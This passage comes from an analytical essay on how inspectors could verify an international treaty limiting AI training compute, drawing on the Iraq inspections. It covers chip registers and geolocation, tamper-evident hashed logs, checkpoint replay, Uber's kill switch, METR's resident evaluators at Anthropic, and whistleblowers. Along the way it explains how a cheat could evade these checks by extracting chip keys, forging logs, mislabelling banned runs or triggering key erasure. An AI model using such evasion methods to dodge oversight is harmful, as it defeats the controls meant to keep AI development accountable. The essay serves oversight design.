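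Sampling is much worse at finding small removals. To have a 90% chance of noticing that one rack out of 1,390 was missing or fake, inspectors would have to check about 1,250 of them, and checking the rest would take little more work. Even one rack would reach the treaty's limit in only about two months. Full counts at long intervals, with cameras running in between, would work better here than frequent small samples.

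Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than

$$d=\frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ the time for the round trip. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and several servers together narrow the area. The owner can delay a reply and make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. The weak point is the secret key. Anyone who extracts it can answer from another computer in the right place while the real chip is somewhere else, much as the stickers did in the warehouse. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips would resist the best-equipped governments, and expect new ones with better security to take at least two years. The chip also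 has to be switched on and connected, so this method would say nothing about one in a crate.

All this equipment might also make a country less willing to admit inspectors. Data centres hold military and commercial secrets, and Coe and Vaynman argued about Iraq that inspections can defeat an agreement by revealing too much, just as they can by revealing too little. Weighing lorries at the gate reveals little. Remote deactivation, which the draft treaty lists among its options, would let foreigners shut down a country's computers, so it seems much harder to accept.

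Baker and colleagues hope that whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work would cover some of the gaps, because these need no new technology. In Iraq, defectors and informants exposed the document store in central Baghdad and the missile parts hidden at the major's villa. Moving 1,390 racks would take dozens of people, any of whom might talk. Moving one lorry-load would take perhaps five, and a government could choose them for their loyalty.

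### Tracing chips from the factory

Advanced AI chips come from a much smaller industry than the one that supplied Iraq's weapons programmes, so some researchers think it would be easier to follow the chips from the factory than to search for them later. Belfield points out that each type of equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that restrict nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips.

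Belfield would give each chip a unique identity and record its owners from the factory to its destruction. He thinks a basic register could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes checks on buyers and on where the chips are after the sale. In the Thai case, Nvidia and Super Micro alerted the authorities, according to the criminal complaint cited by The Daily Signal.

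A register would give inspectors a more reliable material balance than UNSCOM ever had:

$$\text{chips unaccounted for}=\text{made}-\text{destroyed}-\text{located}$$

UNSCOM often had to rely on Iraq's own totals for its weapons. For AI chips, the manufacturers could supply the starting count, and no state could claim to have used up thousands of chips in a war, as Iraq did with its chemical bombs. If chips were missing, inspectors would also have serial numbers to look for.

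This argument is strong for chips that have yet to be made, but weaker for the millions already in use, which nobody tracked centrally when they were sold. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. A year earlier, Belfield had written that most assessments considered the diversion small and insignificant. Even 100,000 H100s in one cluster could reach the draft treaty's limit in under three hours. The range is also so wide that inspectors could not tell a hidden stock of several hundred thousand chips from an error in the estimate.

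The register could also contain false entries. If prosecutors are right about Super Micro, people inside the company arranged the orders and helped to forge the papers that named the buyer. The records would then have been right about how many servers the factory shipped but wrong about where they were. The industry may also not stay so concentrated. China has its own chip industry, and an export ban gives it a good reason to expand. A government that made its own chips could leave some out of the register from the start, as Iraq did with the missile engines it built itself.

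Inspectors would have one advantage over UNSCOM, because missing chips matter less as time passes. Iraq's mustard shells were still potent after a decade, but AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years. Belfield argues that they are hard to stockpile because new generations soon outclass them. If a country could not account for 50,000 chips, the gap might worry its neighbours for five years but matter little after ten. Scher and colleagues' treaty would slow this loss of value, because it would also ban the design of better chips. A hidden stock would then lose value only as the chips wore out.

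## Inspecting digital records that can be deleted or encrypted

Inspectors can find a cluster and count its chips without learning what it has computed. The substation and cooling units show only its capacity, and the chips look the same after a banned training run as after a year of answering customers' questions. To tell which took place, inspectors need the cluster's records, nearly all of which are digital files.

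### What each record could prove

Baker and colleagues argue that much of the work is finding out which models, data and code a cluster used, because inspectors can then run whatever tests the rules require. A natural place to start is the job schedule, a list of which program ran on which chips and when. If it shows one training job running on 2,000 H100s for six days, the run used 288,000 chip-hours, enough to put it slightly over the limit of $10^{24}$ operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

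| Record | What it could prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Job schedule | How many chips worked on a job, and for how long | Staff can leave jobs out or mislabel them |
| Training logs | When a run took place and how quickly the model improved | A program can write false ones |
| Code history | What the programs did and who changed them | Does not show whether anyone ran them |
| Model weights | What the finished model can do | Do not show when or where someone trained it |
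| Power and network data | Whether the chips were busy and working together | Do not show what they computed |
| Staff messages | What people intended and who knew | People can talk in person or use other phones |

Checkpoints are probably the hardest of these records to fake. They are copies of the unfinished weights that the software saves during a long training run so that the run can resume after a fault. Each checkpoint has to follow from the one before by a huge but definite calculation, and inspectors can repeat part of that calculation.

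The draft treaty would also ban some research into better training methods. That work may need few chips, so inspectors would learn little about it from schedules and power data and would depend on code, messages and people instead.

### How digital files differ from paper

In September 1991 the security chief of the nuclear headquarters in Baghdad had about two weeks to remove the sensitive papers and failed. He would have had to sort them by hand, and the engineers still needed them. A company with digital files can use a program to search half a million pages in minutes, and it can send a copy to another country before deleting the original, so its staff can keep using the files. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, fit on a drive that weighs about ten grams.

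Encryption makes clearing faster still. Many organisations encrypt their disks for ordinary security, which means that a program scrambles the files with a secret key and nobody can read them without it. A common type of key is 256 bits long, or 32 bytes. Anyone who erases every copy of the key makes all the files unreadable at once, however many there are. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need, on average,

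$$\frac{2^{255}}{10^{18}}\ \text{seconds}\approx 2\times10^{51}\ \text{years}$$

to find the right one. The clearing time for a data centre's files could therefore be about a second, compared with many hours for Iraq's magnets. A team could seize every disk in the building and learn nothing from them, much as UNSCOM's inspectors learned little from the purged computers they found in Iraq.

Digital records are also easier to forge. Iraq had to haul pieces of ordinary warheads to its destruction sites to mislead inspectors, but a program could write a year of plausible training logs overnight, and a language model could add the staff messages to go with them. The forged records would still have to match records that the site does not control, such as the electricity company's meter readings.

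Digital records are easy to copy, so people make many copies. Computers back up files automatically, engineers keep them on laptops, and outside companies that host code or rent out computing power hold copies and billing records. An owner who wants to destroy a record has to find every copy, including those on other people's machines. UNMOVIC's inspectors had more confidence in records held abroad than in anything they could seize in Iraq, and a commercial AI developer probably leaves more such records than Iraq did. A government running a secret project would be more careful, and could use its own suppliers, keep the backups in one place and forbid laptops.

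### Uber's kill switch

Police and competition authorities still raid offices without warning, and some companies have tried to keep them from the files. *The Uber Files* (July 2022), an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and its media partners, described how the ride-hailing company Uber tried to do this. It drew on 124,000 leaked documents from 2013 to 2017, according to the Washington Examiner's *Uber encouraged staff to use 'kill switch'* (2022).

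Uber's "kill switch" disconnected an office's computers from the company's servers. When French inspectors arrived at its Paris office in November 2014, a company lawyer, Zac de Kievit, emailed his colleagues, "Please kill access now." ICIJ found that Uber used the switch over nearly a year during raids in France, Romania, the Netherlands, Belgium, India and Hungary. In March 2015 about 25 police officers were in the Paris office trying to get into laptops. Mark MacGann, an Uber lobbyist, told an executive that staff had cut access immediately and that the police wouldn't get much, "if anything". Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, personally ordered access cut when police raided the Amsterdam office.

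The police reached the computers before anyone could carry anything out, which would have counted as success by the standards of the 1990s. But the documents were on servers elsewhere, and someone in another country could close the connection. MacGann later said that whenever he was involved, he had acted on orders from San Francisco.

The police did better in a 2015 raid in Brussels, where Business Reporter says officers stopped the staff from contacting headquarters. De Kievit told executives afterwards that there had been no opportunity to use the switch. Four days later, Uber was better prepared for a raid in Paris, and the screens went black soon after the police arrived. ICIJ counts Belgium among the six countries where Uber used the switch, so there may have been another raid there.

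Even if inspectors control the doors, an owner can delete or encrypt networked records until the connection is cut. Inspectors would therefore have to disconnect a data centre from the network as they walked in. That could interrupt service to customers, which would give the owner a legitimate reason to object. It might also backfire, because an owner could set the machines to erase their encryption keys whenever they lost contact with headquarters.

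Kalanick's spokeswoman said that the system deleted no data and that Uber's lawyers had approved it. Uber said it had not used such a switch to obstruct regulators since 2017, and that every company has software to protect its devices remotely, for instance when an employee loses a laptop. This makes inspection harder, because inspectors could hardly ask a data centre to give up a standard security tool, and they could not infer the owner's intentions from finding one. If Uber deleted nothing, a court could still have ordered it to produce the files, but inspectors working under a treaty would have no such court to enforce their requests.

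Uber's kill switch worked during the raids, but the messages ordering its use survived. MacGann, who had received some of those orders, came forward in July 2022 as the source of the leak. Because digital files are easy to copy and move, Uber could put them out of reach of the police, and an employee could take 124,000 documents. But the leak came seven years after most of the raids, and a similar delay would be far too late to stop an AI training run.

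### Fines for deleted messages

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, has also had to deal with deletion. According to its *Summary of Commission Decision of 24 June 2024* (2024), officials inspected the French offices of International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF) from 7 to 10 March 2023, looking for evidence of a cartel among perfume makers. A senior employee learned that he was a target and deleted WhatsApp messages he had exchanged with a competitor. IFF then handed over his phone without mentioning the deletion.

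The inspectors noticed the deletion while examining the phone and restored most, possibly all, of the relevant messages. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024) credits the team's forensic specialists, who have tools to detect and recover deleted data. On many devices, deleting a file only marks its space as free, so the content remains until something overwrites it. An employee deleting messages in a hurry is unlikely to do more than that, but a company that has planned for a raid can destroy the encryption keys, leaving its encrypted records unreadable.

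IFF admitted the deletion on the spot and helped to restore the messages, so the Commission halved its fine to €15.9 million. It was the first fine the Commission had imposed for deleting phone messages during an inspection, but it had punished other tampering before:

| Companies | What they did during an inspection | Fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON (fined 2008) | Broke a seal | €38 million | 0.14% |
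| Suez Environnement and Lyonnaise des Eaux (fined 2011) | Broke a seal | €8 million | 0.065% |
| Energetický a průmyslový holding and EP Investment Advisors (inspected 2009) | Used a blocked email account and diverted incoming emails | €2.5 million | 0.25% |
| IFF (fined 2024) | Deleted WhatsApp messages | €15.9 million | 0.15% |

The Commission also checks a company's answers against other evidence. In September 2025 it fined Eurofield, an artificial turf maker, €172,000 for an incomplete reply to a request for information. Officials had noticed the gaps by comparing the reply with documents from their raids, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission imposes unprecedented fine for incomplete information in an antitrust investigation*. UNSCOM had similarly checked Iraq's declarations against suppliers' records.

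These are only the cases that the Commission detected, and nobody knows how many deletions it missed. The penalties may also be too low to deter a company with a lot to hide. EU law caps a fine for obstructing an inspection at 1% of turnover, but a fine for the cartel itself can reach 10%. For IFF, whose turnover was €10.6 billion, the caps would be about €106 million and €1.06 billion. Suppose that destroying the messages cut the chance of the maximum cartel fine by 20 percentage points. The company would save an expected

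$$0.2\times €1{,}060\ \text{million}=€212\ \text{million}$$

which is twice the highest possible fine for obstruction, even if the inspectors were certain to notice. The Commission can reduce that advantage by counting obstruction as an aggravating factor when it sets the cartel fine, as it has done in several cases.

No one could fine a government that broke an AI treaty in this way. Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could presume a substantive violation when a country refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The rule would be harsh on a country that had really lost its files, and Iraq's experience in the 1990s is a reason to be uneasy about it. It would be fairer if the country had agreed beforehand exactly which records it had to keep.

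### Fixing the records before a visit

Inspectors need not rush to arrive before records are deleted if the site commits itself to those records long before anyone visits. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint, or to work back from the fingerprint to the file.

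An inspection system could use fingerprints as follows:

1. Every day the site's computers write a log, $L_t$. Each entry records a job, the chips it used, when it started and stopped, and the fingerprints of its code, data and checkpoints.
2. The site adds a secret random number, $r_t$, and computes the fingerprint $h_t = H(L_t \,\|\, r_t)$, where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the two files together. The random number stops inspectors from guessing what is in a simple log by hashing every likely version.
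3. The site sends $h_t$ to the inspectors, who store it with the date. A year of these fingerprints takes up less than 12 kilobytes and tells the inspectors nothing about the site's work.
4. At a visit, the inspectors choose some days at random. The site must hand over the logs and random numbers for those days, and the inspectors hash them again. If a result differs from the fingerprint they stored, someone has changed the log.
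5. The inspectors then choose short stretches of the declared training at random. They repeat each one from its starting checkpoint, with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

The last step exposes the site's most valuable secrets, so Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors do it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them. They say this would be hard to achieve. The repeated calculation may also differ slightly from the original, because chips round numbers and the order of the additions can vary. Inspectors would have to allow a margin for this, and a cheat might exploit that margin.

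A site that had sent fingerprints of its records could no longer alter those records undetected. Iraq changed its dates when photographs contradicted them, and tended to admit only what inspectors already knew. A site bound by its fingerprints would have to settle on its account the day it sent them, before it could know what evidence inspectors would find. Deleting logs or using a kill switch wouldn't help, since the site would then fail to produce records it had undertaken to keep.

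The fingerprints make rewriting impossible, but they don't make the original log true. Step 5 is there to catch false entries. Suppose that a declared cluster of 10,000 H100s does one banned run of $10^{24}$ operations in a month and covers it with invented jobs. The run takes about 28 hours, or 3.9% of the month. If the inspectors repeat $n$ random stretches and every invented one fails the test, their chance of finding at least one is

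$$1-(1-0.039)^n$$

which reaches 90% at 58 stretches. If each stretch is 100 chip-hours long, the inspectors need 5,800 chip-hours, which eight chips can supply in a month. Checking a very large cluster could therefore take very little computing power.

The site could cheat more effectively by declaring a banned run under a harmless description than by inventing jobs. Rerunning the calculation would give the same result because the original run was real, so inspectors would have to understand the code as well as rerun it. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such a test among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

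The site could also leave the run out of the log and report the chips as idle. Scher and Thiergart's answer is "compute accounting", in which the site has to show that it doesn't have enough unexplained chip-hours left for a violation. This is the same material balance used for bombs, applied to chip-hours. The banned run needs only 4% of the 10,000-chip cluster's chip-hours over a month, so the site's records would have to be accurate to within 4%. If the site could spread the run over a year, they would have to be accurate to within about 0.3%. A site could easily attribute more idle time than that to breakdowns and repairs.

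Inspectors would therefore need evidence that does not come from the site's staff. Baker and colleagues describe three sources. Chips could record their own activity, which would give the fullest picture, but only if inspectors trusted the chipmakers. Devices on the network cables could copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Inspectors could also fit power meters to existing clusters, which could show whether a supposedly idle chip was busy but not what it was calculating. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify work from power use alone if a determined government tried to disguise it. Most of this equipment still needs development or hard testing.

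One of Scher and Thiergart's proposals depends less on records. Chips that are training a model together have to exchange enormous numbers of adjustments to its weights, while chips that are answering questions only send out text. Inspectors could allow groups of, say, 128 chips to have fast links with each other but only a slow link to everything else. A link that carried a megabyte a second could send more than 150,000 words a second, but it would need over eleven days to send one full set of adjustments for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per adjustment. Inspectors would have to check the cables rather than the logs. The method would get weaker as researchers found ways to train with less communication, and it would not stop a group of 128 chips from training a smaller model by itself.

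Fingerprints would also help with rules about testing. A country might show inspectors a harmless model and give its users or its army a different one. If inspectors hash the weights of the model they test, they can check later whether the deployed model has the same fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this inside a secure area of the chip that runs only programs both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data.

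These checks apply only to clusters that inspectors know about. A hidden cluster sends no fingerprints, so inspectors would have to find it through the physical traces and chip registers described in the last section.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Inspectors who work at a site all year don't need surprise, because they see the records while the staff are still using them and before anyone knows which ones will matter. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said it had started giving this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is doing this because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious users or competitors. The evaluators are supposed to know nearly as much about Anthropic's systems as the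 company does, and to publish their evidence and conclusions.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees have moved into Anthropic and that the company cannot veto their findings. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that they have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The team is about the size of UNSCOM's resident missile team, but UNSCOM's monitors did not regularly search documents or computers, which are most of what METR's evaluators are there to examine.

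The first results came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

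METR's access has already exposed a difference between what Anthropic published and what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a confidential version with a central estimate just below two. In it, Anthropic wrote that this estimate was probably too high, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference is small and both versions could be honest, but an outside inspector with only the public report could not have found it.

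*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), published the month before the evaluators moved in, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The essay also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared the plan to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is weak on the point that matters most for inspection, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Iraq faced the threat of war when it expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors in 1997, whereas Anthropic would face bad publicity if it ended METR's access.

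The criticism is fair if the aim is to catch a company that means to cheat, but METR's job is to assess risks, and Anthropic invited it in. A treaty inspectorate could use the same working arrangement without making it voluntary. Resident inspectors could still miss a secret project if staff discussed it on channels the inspectors did not use, or ran it in another building. If the inspectors searched for files with the company's own software, the company could see their searches and learn what they suspected.

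### Interviews and whistleblowers

Even after files are gone, people remember what they did. Inspectors who already hold fingerprints of the logs could ask an operator what ran on a particular night and compare the answer with the schedule. But interviews work only if people cannot lie convincingly or are willing to talk, and most of the Iraqis UNMOVIC asked to interview in private refused.

A whistleblower chooses to talk, so inspectors don't have to guess whom to ask. The chance of hearing from one depends on how many people know the secret. If each of $m$ people independently has a probability $q$ of reporting it in a given year, then the chance that at least one does is

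$$1-(1-q)^m$$

With $q$ at 2%, this gives about 10% for five people and 87% for a hundred. The result is too high for large groups, because people in the same programme face the same threats and watch one another. The formula also assumes that a government cannot pick staff for loyalty, but Iraq did.

Protecting people who report would raise $q$. Baker and colleagues suggest programmes in which employees report privately, and only about breaches of the rules, so that their reports do not reveal trade or military secrets. Companies and governments would find that easier to accept than leaks to newspapers. Protecting someone from their own government is much harder. MacGann could identify himself publicly after leaking Uber's files, but an engineer in a military AI programme might have to leave the country first, probably with their family.

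Whistleblowers matter most for the research that the draft treaty would ban, since a few people with a few chips could do it and leave little else for inspectors to find. These projects also have the smallest $m$. It may shrink further because AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, which leaves fewer people who might report a project.
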